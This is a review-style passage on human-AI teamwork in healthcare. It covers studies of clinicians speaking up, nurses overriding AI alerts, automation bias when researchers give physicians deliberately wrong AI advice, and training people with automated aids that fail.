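Bienefeld, Kolbe and colleagues (2023), in *Human-AI teaming*, watched practising clinicians use a machine they already knew from their own wards. People in the drone experiments had worked with an agent built for the laboratory, or with a researcher pretending to be one. Bienefeld and colleagues also recorded when people voiced doubts, whereas Edmondson's surveys and interviews had asked people whether they felt able to.

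The researchers randomly assigned 180 doctors and nurses from the intensive-care unit of a large Swiss teaching hospital to 45 teams of four during their yearly simulation training. Some participants knew each other, but none had worked in the same team before. Each team treated a mannequin with realistic vital signs in one of three emergencies: a heart attack that disturbed the heart's rhythm, multiple injuries with a collapsed lung, or septic shock, in which an infection makes blood pressure fall dangerously. Two senior doctors scored each team's diagnosis and treatment from recordings, using a checklist of 29 to 34 items.

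The AI system was a ventilator that the paper calls Autovent. It continuously measures signs such as the patient's oxygen level and muscle activity, and automatically adjusts the breathing support, a task doctors and nurses used to do by hand. Every team member had used it for at least six months, and for almost three years on average. Its screen showed data that might help explain why the patient was getting worse, but it did not diagnose or recommend drugs, and a team could treat the patient correctly without consulting it.

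### Knowing who knows what

Bienefeld and her colleagues were interested in transactive memory, a team's knowledge of who knows what. Wegner, Raymond and Erber (1991), in *Transactive Memory in Close Relationships*, give the example of a blackout in which one partner may not know where the candles are but can find them by asking the other.

Their experiment used 59 dating couples. Some people stayed with their partner and others joined a stranger, and each pair tried to memorise 64 items from categories such as food and history. Without assigned categories, couples remembered 31.4 items between them and strangers 27.6. When the experimenters told each person which categories to remember, strangers managed 30.1 but couples only 23.8. The imposed division of labour seems to have clashed with the unwritten one the couples already had.

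The result comes from students memorising lists, a task very different from intensive care, but it is a reason for caution about role clarity. A hospital that assigns new roles when it introduces an AI system may disrupt an arrangement that already works.

In a team with a self-adjusting ventilator, transactive memory has to include what the machine has recorded. Bienefeld and colleagues expected this to help because groups tend to discuss what all their members already know, and each confirmation makes the shared information seem more important. A machine may hold a fact that nobody has mentioned, and social pressure doesn't affect what it records. But *Fostering Collective Intelligence in Human–AI Collaboration* warns that people may rely on an AI system so much that they stop building their own knowledge.

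### Analysing 9,850 events

An observer who did not know the hypotheses coded each relevant act in the recordings as one of five types: asking a colleague for information, consulting the ventilator, using other equipment, proposing a new hypothesis about the diagnosis, or speaking up. Consulting the ventilator meant silently opening tabs on the screen and studying the data, often while changing a setting. Speaking up meant voicing a doubt about what a colleague was saying or doing, or contradicting it.

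The researchers then used lag sequential analysis, which tests whether one behaviour follows another more often than expected by chance. Lehmann-Willenbrock and Allen (2017), in *Modeling Temporal Interaction Dynamics in Organizational Settings*, give the example of testing whether statements that analyse a problem trigger solutions. Counting each kind of statement can't show this, because a meeting could contain many of both without the solutions following the analysis.

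Suppose a recording contains 1,000 events, including 200 looks at the ventilator and 80 doubts. If the order were random, a doubt would come directly after 8% of the looks, or 16 of them. If the real number is 24, then

*z* = (24 − 16) / √(16 × 0.8 × 0.92) ≈ 2.3

where 0.8 is the share of events that are not looks and 0.92 the share that are not doubts. A *z* above 1.96 means that the sequence is more common than chance would easily explain, and a *z* below −1.96 means that it is rarer.

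Bienefeld and colleagues analysed only how each event related to the one directly before it, which *Using State Space Grids for Modeling Temporal Team Dynamics* calls lag 1. This can miss connections between events that are further apart. If a nurse checks the ventilator, asks a colleague a question and then voices a doubt, the analysis links the doubt to the question but not to the ventilator check.

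### What followed a look at the ventilator

The researchers divided the teams at the median performance score, with 22 teams above it and 23 at or below it. The p-values here follow from the published *z*-scores:

| First event | Next event | Higher-performing teams | Lower-performing teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consulting the ventilator | New hypothesis | *z* = 3.01 (p = .003) | *z* = 1.55 (p = .12) |
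| Consulting the ventilator | Speaking up | *z* = 5.09 (p < .001) | *z* = 0.87 (p = .38) |
| Asking a colleague | New hypothesis | *z* = −2.68 (p = .007) | *z* = −3.03 (p = .002) |
| Asking a colleague | Speaking up | *z* = −2.06 (p = .04) | *z* = −1.92 (p = .055) |

In the better teams, people tended to propose an idea or voice a doubt right after somebody consulted the ventilator, but neither pattern was clear in the other teams. In both groups, new ideas and doubts were less common than expected by chance after somebody asked a colleague for information, although the last result in the table just misses significance.

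A high *z*-score does not mean a large effect. If the 9,850 events were spread evenly over the teams, the published averages imply that a doubt directly followed about 11 of every 100 looks at the ventilator in the better teams, compared with eight expected by chance. In the other teams, a doubt followed about seven of every 100 looks, which is close to chance.

The better teams spoke up 5.7 times per 20 minutes and the others 4.7 times, which is not a significant difference (p = .36). The groups also did not differ significantly in how often they consulted the ventilator (16.5 times for the better teams and 19.1 for the others, p = .40). With only 45 teams, the study could have missed a moderate difference. Still, a manager would have had trouble telling the better teams from the others by counting the doubts they voiced.

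Somebody in the recordings asked a colleague whether the patient's heartbeat had already been slow when the colleague arrived. A question like that may well lead to several more before anyone draws a conclusion, so the negative results for colleagues do not show that asking one keeps people quiet. The coding rules may also have contributed to these results. Observers counted a doubt only if it came after somebody had consulted the ventilator or a colleague, so a doubt that directly followed consulting the ventilator could not also directly follow consulting a colleague. The positive results for the ventilator and the negative ones for colleagues are therefore partly the same finding.

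### Problems with the statistics

The paper gives p = .012 for the *z* of 1.55, which would make the result significant. The correct value is about .12, so somebody probably misplaced a digit. Several other p-values are slightly wrong because they equal the height of the bell curve at *z* instead of the area in its tails. The researchers may have used the wrong spreadsheet function. Correcting these values doesn't change whether any of the other results are significant.

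The comparison between the groups is a more important problem. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* describes it as very common but incorrect to conclude that two groups differ because an effect is significant in one and not in the other. The difference itself needs a test, and a rough one is to divide the gap between the two *z*-scores by √2. For speaking up after consulting the ventilator, this gives 3.0 (p = .003), so the groups probably did differ. For new hypotheses it gives only 1.0 (p = .30), so the claim that better teams made more use of the ventilator's data to form them is unproven.

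Even the result for speaking up is less certain than it looks because, as in Johnson's drone experiment, the analysis treats events from the same team as independent. The median split also puts two teams with almost equal scores into opposite groups.

The type of emergency might explain some of the pattern. A collapsed lung affects the ventilator's readings more directly than a disturbed heart rhythm does. If more of the teams treating the collapsed lung scored above the median, the higher-scoring group would have had more to discuss about the ventilator. The paper does not report results separately for each emergency.

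### Pointing to the machine's data

Bienefeld and colleagues suggest that people find it easier to voice a doubt when they can point to the ventilator's data. Someone who contradicts a colleague risks being wrong in public, starting a conflict or seeming disloyal to the team. Colleagues may be less likely to blame that person if the objection is based on the ventilator's readings.

In one example from the recordings that fits this idea, a team member rejected a colleague's diagnosis of pressure around the heart, saying that the ventilator showed far too little air moving with each breath. But the same person also couldn't hear clear breathing in the right lung through a stethoscope, so the ventilator wasn't the only reason for the doubt.

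Differences in skill may explain the findings more simply than fear does. Skilled clinicians may notice something on the screen that contradicts the diagnosis, and say so. Their skill would also explain why their teams performed better. The study was observational, so it cannot rule out this explanation.

If fear is the reason, the machine's data should help most when a nurse contradicts a senior doctor, and hardly at all when the senior doctor contradicts the nurse. The observers logged who did what and to whom, so researchers could use the recordings to compare the two cases, but the paper gives no results by profession. It also doesn't show whether the person who spoke had looked at the screen.

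It is also unclear whether the AI made a difference. An ordinary ventilator can display the volume of air in each breath too. The observers recorded when people looked at other equipment, such as heart monitors, but the paper does not report how often doubts followed. If doubts followed just as often, having a reading to point to would be what helps people disagree, whether or not the machine adjusts itself.

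The study provides even less evidence about psychological safety. Trainers introduced the exercise in a way meant to make everyone feel safe, but the researchers did not measure whether it worked. All the teams had the same kind of introduction, so they could not be compared with teams deliberately made to feel less safe. That comparison would be important because data from a machine should matter most in teams where people are afraid to disagree.

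Bienefeld and colleagues also see a danger in their idea. People who get used to hiding behind the technology may keep quiet about doubts that no data support, although these can be equally valid. The nurse whose patient looks grey despite a low risk score has this kind of doubt. Nurses who question an AI alert are in the same position, because the machine's output contradicts them.

All the doubts in the study were about what colleagues said or did. Nobody had to question the ventilator, and the researchers did not make it fail, so the results can't show whether teams catch a machine's errors. If the ventilator's data were wrong, citing them could make a mistaken objection more convincing.

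### Newer studies of clinical teams

There still seems to be no direct replication. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies published up to October 2025, 88 of them on interpreting scans and other diagnostic tests. Among the 57 that measured trust, 41 used self-reports and only 17 observed behaviour. Shaikh and Eppich (2026), in *The next frontier in healthcare simulation is human-AI teaming*, describe the science as "in its infancy". They point out that the usual tools for rating clinical teamwork were designed for all-human teams and do not measure how well a team draws information from an AI system or decides to override it.

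Two newer simulations test parts of the idea. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) examined whether a nurse can sway a doctor by agreeing with an AI system. Each of 38 intensive-care physicians saw six simulated patients with sepsis and chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure. They then saw recommendations that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had written these and made two of the six unsafe.

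The physicians said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones if the system were about to carry them out automatically. In one of the two unsafe cases, a researcher playing the bedside nurse then tried up to three times, following a script, to change the physician's mind. Only two physicians, both junior, switched from stopping the unsafe recommendation to accepting it.

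Siding with the machine therefore gave the nurse little influence. But she was defending bad advice, and her script covered the technology's benefits, its limitations and the legal position. A nurse who could support a sound objection with a reading from the patient might have more influence. Bienefeld and colleagues recorded whether people spoke up, but not whether this changed anyone's mind.

Physicians also wanted a second opinion more often after seeing an unsafe recommendation (57% of cases) than before seeing any recommendation (40%). Asking was easy in the simulation because nobody had to wake a senior colleague. The 19 physicians whose eye movements the researchers could track looked at the AI's screen 37% more often when a recommendation was unsafe. They did not look significantly more often at the patient, the chart or the monitor, where they could have found evidence of what was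 wrong with the advice.

The other simulation suggests that consulting a machine can replace discussion. In *Integrating Large Language Models Into Trauma Education for Medical Students*, Gustafsson, Lehtonen-Smeds and Pakkasjärvi (2026) randomly gave four of eight student teams access to a chatbot while they worked through 18 trauma scenarios. The teams with the chatbot tended to talk less, and in several scenarios the students turned to the laptop or silently read the chatbot's answers. Instructors rated the chatbot teams' teamwork at 3, 3, 4 and 5 out of 5, and gave the other four teams a 5 each.

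That difference was not statistically significant (p = .08), but with four teams on each side, the p-value would have been about .03 even if every team in one group had scored higher than every team in the other. The instructors also knew which teams had the chatbot, which may have influenced their ratings. The teams with the chatbot were no more accurate, but they used a small, free model from 2024 and asked it questions in Finnish, so their accuracy is weak evidence about current systems. A better model might not make the students talk more, and its fluent answers could give them less reason to.

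Members of the better Swiss teams tended to look at the machine before speaking, while the Finnish students often looked at it instead of speaking. The Swiss clinicians were experienced and had used their ventilator for years, and they had to interpret the data it displayed, whereas the students could ask their system for an answer. A hospital could encourage discussion by having whoever consults the system read out what it shows, much as pilots call out a change in the autopilot's mode. Colleagues could then question the information before the team acted on it. Other researchers have built AI systems that argue for a minority view.

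## Nurses who follow or override AI alerts

Clej, Fizedean and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 nurses at a hospital in Timișoara, Romania, for *Why Nurses Intend to Override AI Alerts*. Nurses who felt less psychologically safe in their teams reported a stronger intention to override the alerts. This is the opposite of what we would expect if psychological safety made people more willing to challenge a machine.

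The hospital has 1,140 beds and was partway through adding AI tools to its electronic records when the survey ran, from January to March 2025. One tool gave each patient a colour-coded risk score and prompted nurses to act when the score crossed a threshold. Another reordered nurses' task lists by estimated urgency, and a third suggested text for their notes. Only 47 of the nurses had received any formal training in these tools. The others learned to use them on the job, so some of their answers may reflect a general opinion of AI more than experience with it.

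The researchers measured override intention with eight short scenarios. In one, a risk score marks a stable patient as high-risk, and the nurse rates from 1 to 5 how likely she would be to dismiss the alert and continue with her own plan. Totals could range from 8 to 40, and the average was 14.3, or less than 2 out of 5 per scenario. Most of these nurses therefore said they would usually go along with the system.

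### Alert fatigue and moral distress

Alert fatigue is the dulled response that develops when people see too many alerts, many of them irrelevant. Moral distress is the strain of knowing the right thing to do and feeling unable to do it, for example when a nurse feels pushed to follow a recommendation she thinks is wrong for her patient. The survey covered both, along with mental workload, sleep, resilience and Edmondson's seven statements about psychological safety. Together with the nurses' unit, shift and background, these measures explained 34% of the variation in override intention.

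| Measure | Difference in override intention for each standard deviation, other things equal |
|---|---|
| Alert fatigue | 0.32 standard deviations higher |
| Moral distress | 0.24 higher |
| Psychological safety | 0.17 lower |
| Mental workload | 0.13 higher |
| Resilience | 0.13 lower |
| Poor sleep | 0.11 higher |

Psychological safety is weakly linked to nurses' intention to override AI alerts. A nurse who scored five points higher on the safety scale, a little over one standard deviation, scored about one point lower on override intention.

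Alert fatigue had the strongest link to nurses' intention to override alerts. The most fatigued third of the nurses averaged 18.9 on override intention, compared with 9.4 for the least fatigued third. In the most fatigued third, 42% also said they were likely to leave their job within a year, compared with 13% of the least fatigued.

But part of this link comes from overlap between the questions. One statement on the fatigue scale is "I find myself dismissing on-screen alerts without fully reading them," and a nurse who agrees with it will naturally also say she would dismiss an alert in a scenario. The moral distress scale has a similar problem, because a nurse can feel pressured to follow a recommendation against her judgement only if she already disagrees with it.

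Clej and colleagues propose that constant alerts wear nurses down and add to their moral distress, and that nurses then override alerts to protect themselves. In their analysis, moral distress accounted for about a third of the association between nurses' alert fatigue and their intention to override alerts. This indirect association through moral distress was 0.142 among nurses whose psychological safety was one standard deviation below average, and 0.041 among those one standard deviation above.

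Through this route, an increase of one standard deviation in alert fatigue was associated with a rise of about 1.0 point on the override scale where psychological safety was low, and about 0.3 points where it was high. Both increases are small on a scale that spans 32 points. Still, the pattern makes sense if nurses who can tell a colleague that an alert conflicts with what they see have less need to resolve the conflict alone.

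### Why nurses who feel unsafe might override more

The researchers had predicted this direction, arguing that nurses who fear the consequences of speaking up can start to override alerts covertly or by reflex, while nurses who feel safe can decide more deliberately.

Someone who is afraid to voice a doubt, like the nurse on the night shift, can still quietly act on it. In that case, psychological safety would reduce overriding because people would discuss their doubts instead, and the team would be better off. The survey cannot confirm this because nurses were asked how likely they were to override, dismiss or modify a recommendation, not whether they would tell anyone.

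Exhaustion, rather than fear, could explain the same result. A tired nurse may dismiss alerts without thinking and also view her colleagues more negatively. Nurses on rotating or night shifts slept worse, felt less safe and had a stronger intention to override (16.2, compared with 13.1 for day staff). The regression adjusted for shift and sleep, but five questions about sleep cannot fully measure exhaustion.

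Cause and effect could also be reversed, and overriding alerts could make nurses feel unsafe. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes how this might happen. Adam Hart, a nurse in Nevada, was helping in the emergency department when an AI system raised a sepsis alert for an elderly woman with very low blood pressure. The charge nurse told him to start intravenous fluids. Hart saw that the woman had a dialysis catheter, a sign that her kidneys were failing, and warned that the fluid could flood her lungs. The charge nurse pointed to the alert and insisted, but Hart refused. A doctor overheard them and ordered a drug that raised her blood pressure without adding fluid.

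Hart overrode the alert and spoke up. This worked because a doctor happened to be close enough to hear. A nurse who loses such an argument may later report low psychological safety and a strong intention to override. A legal right to override, such as the one proposed in the US, would strengthen the nurse's position but would not make it comfortable to defy a colleague.

Poor alerts might cause both the arguments between colleagues and the overrides. The hospital in Timișoara switched on its tools at different times in different units. If the risk score worked badly on one ward, nurses there would see more false alerts, argue more with colleagues who wanted to follow the protocol, and have better reasons to override. The researchers had no logs of how many alerts each nurse received or how each nurse responded to them.

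These explanations call for different remedies. If nurses override alerts out of fear, a ward manager can help by responding well to their doubts. If they override alerts because the alerts are poor, making them feel safer will do little unless somebody also uses their complaints to fix the alerts. A survey at one point in time cannot separate the two explanations. Xie, Liu and He (2026) also make this point in their review, *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity*. A better study would measure psychological safety before a hospital introduces the system, then log each alert, each override and whether the nurse discussed it with anyone.

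### Inconsistent numbers

Even the link with psychological safety is less certain than the regression suggests. The simple correlation between safety and override intention was −0.18, so safety alone accounts for about 3% of the variation. Recalculating the regression from the paper's table of correlations gives a coefficient of about −0.01 for psychological safety instead of −0.17, and the six measures of workload and wellbeing explain about 19% of the variation. The published model also includes unit, shift and background, but these would have to explain a further 15% or so to reach the reported 34%.

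Other figures also conflict. The correlation between alert fatigue and override intention (0.38) implies that override intention differs by about 5.5 points between the most and least fatigued thirds of nurses, but the reported gap is 9.5. The paper also reports that the indirect link through moral distress falls by 0.014 for each standard deviation increase in psychological safety. At that rate, the link would differ by about 0.03 between nurses who felt safe and those who felt unsafe, but the reported difference is 0.10.

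At least one of the tables must therefore contain errors. But nurses who felt safer showed no sign of being more willing to override alerts in any of these figures.

### Over-trusting and resistant nurses

Clej and colleagues also used latent profile analysis, a statistical method that groups people with similar scores. They concluded that 26.8% of the nurses over-trusted AI, 41.0% had balanced trust and 32.2% resisted it.

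The researchers grouped the nurses using only the six measures of workload and wellbeing, although these labels suggest that they grouped them by how they treated the AI. Afterwards they compared the groups' attitudes to AI and chose the names. They called the nurses under the least strain "over-trusting" and those under the most strain "AI-resistant".

A nurse could therefore be placed in the over-trusting group because she slept well, felt safe and was not tired of alerts. The study did not check whether she accepted wrong advice. Her group also scored highest on a five-item scale about when to accept and when to question AI output. Elsewhere the paper treats high scores on that scale as a sign of balanced trust, which would make her group the best calibrated.

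Calling nurses "resistant" can be just as misleading. Scientific American also interviewed Melissa Beebe, a nurse and union representative at UC Davis Health in California. The hospital had tried a chest sensor that tracked patients' vital signs. Beebe found its alerts vague and felt that managers saw nurses who asked questions about it as resistant to technology. After about a year, the hospital decided not to adopt the sensor because its alerts offered no clear advantage over the existing monitors.

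### When overriding is the right decision

Xie and colleagues note that a nurse may override an alert because it repeats an earlier one, arrives at the wrong moment or concerns an exception she already knows about. An override is therefore not proof of fatigue or carelessness.

An override can be a decision to check before acting on an alert. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* reports on a primary-care alert about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Users overrode the alert 742 of the 1,243 times it appeared. In 88% of those overrides, the reason they selected was that they would repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient, though some may have clicked whichever reason was quickest. A hospital that tried to reduce its override rate might discourage those checks.

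Whether overriding the AI helps also depends on how good the person's own judgement is. Tajima (2026) includes this in a model of nurses' errors in *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing*, where nurses err if they follow the AI when it is wrong or override it when their own judgement is wrong.

 

The Timișoara survey measured neither the AI's accuracy nor the nurses', so a strong intention to override could be good or bad for patients. Suppose the AI is right 85% of the time and a nurse working alone is right 70% of the time. If she uses her own judgement instead of the AI's recommendation in a random half of cases, she will be wrong 22.5% of the time, compared with 15% if she always follows the AI. If her own judgement is right 95% of the time, overriding the AI in half of cases lowers her error rate from 15% to 10%.

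### Emergency nurses using AI triage

In *Psychological safety and perceived risk are associated with emergency nurses' intention*, Jiang, Kong and colleagues (2026) surveyed nurses in Shanghai about psychological safety towards the AI itself. They defined it as nurses' perceived ability to use, question, override or report concerns about AI recommendations without fear of blame. This fills a gap in Edmondson's scale, which has no statements about machines.

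The researchers surveyed 162 triage nurses in nine emergency departments between June and August 2025. All had used the same AI system for at least three months. It read patients' vital signs and complaints and recommended one of four levels of urgency, but the nurse made the final decision.

Nurses who felt safer had a more favourable attitude to the system (coefficient 0.40), as did those who thought it suited their work (0.48) and those who thought it gave understandable reasons (0.39). These three factors explained 57% of the variation in attitude. A more favourable attitude predicted a stronger intention to keep using the system (0.63), and the model explained 41% of the variation in that intention. Multiplying 0.40 by 0.63 gives about 0.25, so the intention to keep using the system would be about a quarter of a standard deviation stronger in a nurse who felt one standard deviation safer.

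Jiang and colleagues also expected a favourable attitude to have less influence among nurses who worried about errors and liability. The evidence for this was weak. The effect was −0.139 (p = .039), but its 95% confidence interval (−0.255 to 0.021) included zero.

The survey's outcome was nurses' intention to use the system, so it cannot show whether nurses who felt free to override the AI did so more often or at the right moments. The definition of psychological safety mentions overriding, but the three statements about safety, as the paper describes them, cover only using the system, questioning it and reporting concerns.

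The survey also seems to have measured nurses' individual views more than a belief shared by a team. Differences between hospitals accounted for an estimated 0% of the variation, so nurses in the same department agreed no more than nurses in different ones. That estimate is rough because there were only nine hospitals, but Jiang and colleagues also describe what they measured as an individual perception.

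In both surveys, nurses who felt safer were somewhat more willing to go along with AI, much as the consultants who felt safer were more likely to adopt it. These nurses may accept more right advice, more wrong advice or both.

### What nurses do when the AI is wrong

To find out whether nurses are right to follow or override AI alerts, researchers have to observe decisions in cases where the researchers know the right answer. Few studies of nurses do this. Shaleah, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Developing a Future‐Ready Nursing Workforce*, reviewed 38 studies of AI in nursing and found only two with a randomised or quasi-experimental design.

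Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods, engineers at Ohio State University, published one of the largest experiments in *npj Digital Medicine* in June 2025. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) reports that 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed ten patient cases in a simulation of remote monitoring. They saw the patient's details, vital signs and laboratory results, and rated their concern from 0 to 10. Good performance meant high concern for patients heading for an emergency and low concern for the others.

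Participants worked under four conditions: with no AI help, with a predicted percentage chance of an emergency, with annotations that highlighted relevant data, and with both the prediction and the annotations.

In *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025), the researchers report that their participants did 53% to 67% better with AI than without it when its predictions were most correct. When the predictions were most misleading, participants did 96% to 120% worse than without AI.

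Performance can be more than 100% worse because the percentages refer to how well people told emergencies from other cases. Suppose that without AI they rated emergency patients three points higher than the others on average. An improvement of 60% would widen that gap to 4.8 points. At 100% worse, the gap would disappear, and at 120% worse, people would be more worried about the other patients than about the emergencies.

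The harm extended to patients whom participants judged easily without the algorithm. The algorithm performed poorly on some of these patients, and its misleading predictions led participants to misjudge them too. In principle, nurses and the AI could have compensated for each other's weaknesses, but the nurses followed the AI on patients they would have judged better themselves.

An average can hide this. If a system performed at its best for 85% of patients and at its worst for 15%, the gap in concern between emergencies and other cases would still widen by about a third on average. A hospital that looked only at the average would conclude that the system helped, even though its nurses could no longer recognise an emergency in some patients. The Ohio State researchers therefore recommend testing people and AI together, and reporting results separately for cases where the AI does well, moderately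 and badly.

### What explanations changed

The annotations did little to protect people from a bad prediction, even when the highlighted data did not support it. When participants saw the prediction, which appeared as a solid red bar, adding annotations made no significant difference. Rayo said that the bar "swept everything else away". Without the prediction, good annotations helped participants and misleading ones harmed them, though both effects were weaker than the prediction's.

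In the Shanghai study, nurses liked the system more if they thought it gave explanations. But explanations may make nurses like an AI system more without helping them notice when it is wrong.

Participants probably did not make these errors out of fear of colleagues, because they rated each case themselves and had no senior colleague to contradict. They did not reliably recognise which predictions were wrong. The researchers concluded from follow-up analyses that participants had not simply stopped trying or left the decision to the AI. Like Skitka's students, they seem to have had no doubts to voice, and psychological safety does not create doubts.

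Nearly all the participants in the experiment were students, and the 12 licensed nurses were too few to show how experienced staff would have done. The ratings did not affect any patient, and participants could not go to the bedside, where a nurse might notice that a patient was grey or confused.

Practising nurses interviewed for *The Double-Edged Sword Effect of AI Application Among Clinical Nurses* said they cross-checked AI output against other sources. One explained, "If findings contradict my foundational knowledge, I reevaluate and reassess AI's conclusions." This reassessment protects patients only when the nurse notices a contradiction, and the Ohio State results suggest that a prediction can keep people from noticing one.

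### Accepting advice that they trust less

Nurses may also sense that something is wrong and accept the advice anyway. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) gave 59 nurses and nine physicians 21 short written cases, each with an AI recommendation. The researchers made 11 of the recommendations wrong. Participants accepted or rejected each recommendation, rated their trust in it, and then learned whether it was right.

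The nurses trusted wrong recommendations less than right ones, by about 0.8 of a point on a seven-point scale, but still accepted half of the wrong ones. They also rejected about 16% of the right ones. By the reliance formula, this behavior does better than accepting every recommendation only if the AI is right less than about 75% of the time.

The results are averages, so some participants may have doubted and rejected the wrong advice while others believed and accepted it. The participants also came from an online panel, and nobody verified that they were nurses or physicians. Still, a hospital that monitors only how much its staff trust an AI system could miss a lot of wrong advice that they accept.

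Experience may help people tell good advice from bad, though the evidence is mixed. In this experiment, participants with more than ten years' experience showed a larger difference in trust between right and wrong recommendations, a result Choudhury and colleagues treat as exploratory. Tajima cites an experiment in which 223 physicians and nurses assessed wounds with AI advice, and those who had worked longer were less swayed by wrong recommendations. But the Ohio State researchers say that neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicts who will recover from its mistakes.

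Immediate feedback did not clearly help participants in Choudhury's experiment judge when to trust the AI. They learned the right answer after every case and gained or lost points for their decision, but the difference between their trust in right and wrong advice did not clearly grow over the 21 cases. One reason may be that the cases had little in common. A nurse who learns that the AI was wrong about one patient has reason to be warier in general, but she still doesn't know which recommendation to doubt next. She would need to see enough of the AI's errors to find out what they share.

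## Physicians trained to use AI and then given wrong advice

In Choudhury's experiment, learning the right answer after every case did little to teach clinicians which advice to doubt. A course on how AI systems fail might do more, because it can cover kinds of error that clinicians haven't seen yet. In the summer of 2025, researchers in Pakistan recruited physicians who had taken such a course and gave half of them some wrong advice.

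### Twenty hours of training

In the trial described in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), all 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. The entry criteria in Find Trial's *Measuring automation bias in doctors using AI for diagnosis* required hands-on practice and at least 10 hours of training.

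The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o) and conventional medical references. The researchers randomly chose 22 physicians to receive the unaltered recommendations. The other 22 received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Three physicians who did not know which group an answer came from scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

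| Outcome | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages include the three cases in which both groups could see sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the whole gap comes from the other three cases. Physicians with faulty advice would then have chosen the right diagnosis about 62% of the time in those three.

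Some of the physicians may never have read the faulty advice. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT. If the faulty advice affected only those who consulted it, and they were otherwise as able as the rest, they got only about half of the cases with faulty advice right.

### Two missing comparison groups

The paper concludes that wrong advice degrades performance "even in AI-trained physicians". The trial cannot show whether the training helped, because every physician in it had taken the course. Untrained physicians might have got only 40% of the cases with wrong advice right, which would mean the course protected people a great deal, or 62%, which would mean it made no difference. They might even have done better than that, if the course made physicians more willing to use ChatGPT. *The impact of large language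 models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* (2025), a trial with 60 physicians in Pakistan, cannot settle this either, because all of them had been trained too.

The trial of faulty advice also had no group working without ChatGPT. In the three faulty cases, only one group could read a sound recommendation. A physician who rejected every wrong recommendation and used her own judgement would show no automation bias, but she might still do worse than a colleague with good advice. The gap between the groups therefore combines the harm from wrong advice with the loss of help from right advice. The Ohio State experiment with nursing students did include a condition without AI, and people did worse with misleading predictions than without AI.

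General instruction has had mixed results in other fields. Explaining automation bias reduced commission errors in Skitka's study, but warning drone teams about an unreliable pilot did not clearly help them, and giving consultants an overview of GPT-4 did not help them with the business case.

Professional experience helps physicians resist wrong AI advice, but not enough. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system credible, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. With wrong suggestions, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

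An error rate of 12 in 40 is probably much higher than a hospital would accept, and the radiologists were not treating patients. But people usually see a new system succeed at first, as the radiologists did with the ten correct suggestions at the start.

### Practising with an aid that fails

Dietrich Manzey and his colleagues at the Berlin Institute of Technology did the opposite and let people see the system fail early on. Participants looked after a spacecraft's simulated life-support system. When a fault occurred, such as a leaking valve, an automated aid raised an alarm, diagnosed the fault and helped with the repair. Participants could verify the diagnosis from tank levels, gas flows and graphs, but they had to click on each reading to see it, so the researchers could measure how much they checked.

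Bahner, Hüper and Manzey published the first of these training experiments in 2008. Of the 24 participants, those who experienced failures of the aid during training later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly than the others. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports that 21% of the participants still followed the aid when it eventually gave a wrong diagnosis. Most of them had not checked the diagnosis properly.

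A second experiment, *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008), used a different kind of failure. The researchers told all participants that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. Half also practised with an aid that missed two of ten faults, and an experimenter made sure they noticed the misses. In the test that followed, the aid missed two faults and misdiagnosed one.

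| Error in the test | Warned only | Warned and practised with missed faults |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooked the first fault that the aid missed | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second fault that the aid missed | 22% | 18% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | About three-quarters | About three-quarters |

Practice greatly reduced omission errors the first time the aid missed a fault. By the second time, the other group had caught up, so they seem to have learned more from one real failure than from the warning. The analysis included only 23 people, but the first difference is large enough to be hard to attribute to chance.

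Practice with missed faults did not reduce commission errors. People looked at more readings when the aid gave no alarm, but they verified its diagnoses no more thoroughly than the group that had only been warned. In the earlier research, people who practiced with wrong diagnoses verified diagnoses more carefully but were no more watchful when there was no alarm. Bahner and colleagues conclude that training should include failures of every function the aid performs.

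That is feasible for an aid that only detects and diagnoses faults. A language model can fail in many more ways. It might leave out a diagnosis, recommend the wrong test or get a patient's temperature wrong, and nobody can list all its errors in advance. If practice protects people only against the kinds of failure they have encountered, a training course can cover only the most common or most dangerous ones.

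### How long the lesson lasts

In *Misuse of automation* (2010), Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey followed 88 engineering students as they gained experience with a similar aid. Half got a wrong diagnosis from it at the start of the session. All then worked with a reliable aid for five or 20 faults before it gave a wrong diagnosis.

Of the students who had not encountered a failure before, 20.4% followed this wrong diagnosis, compared with 4.5% of those who had. The number of correct diagnoses in between made no clear difference. The reduction in errors was statistically significant, but its size is uncertain because there were only 11 commission errors in total.

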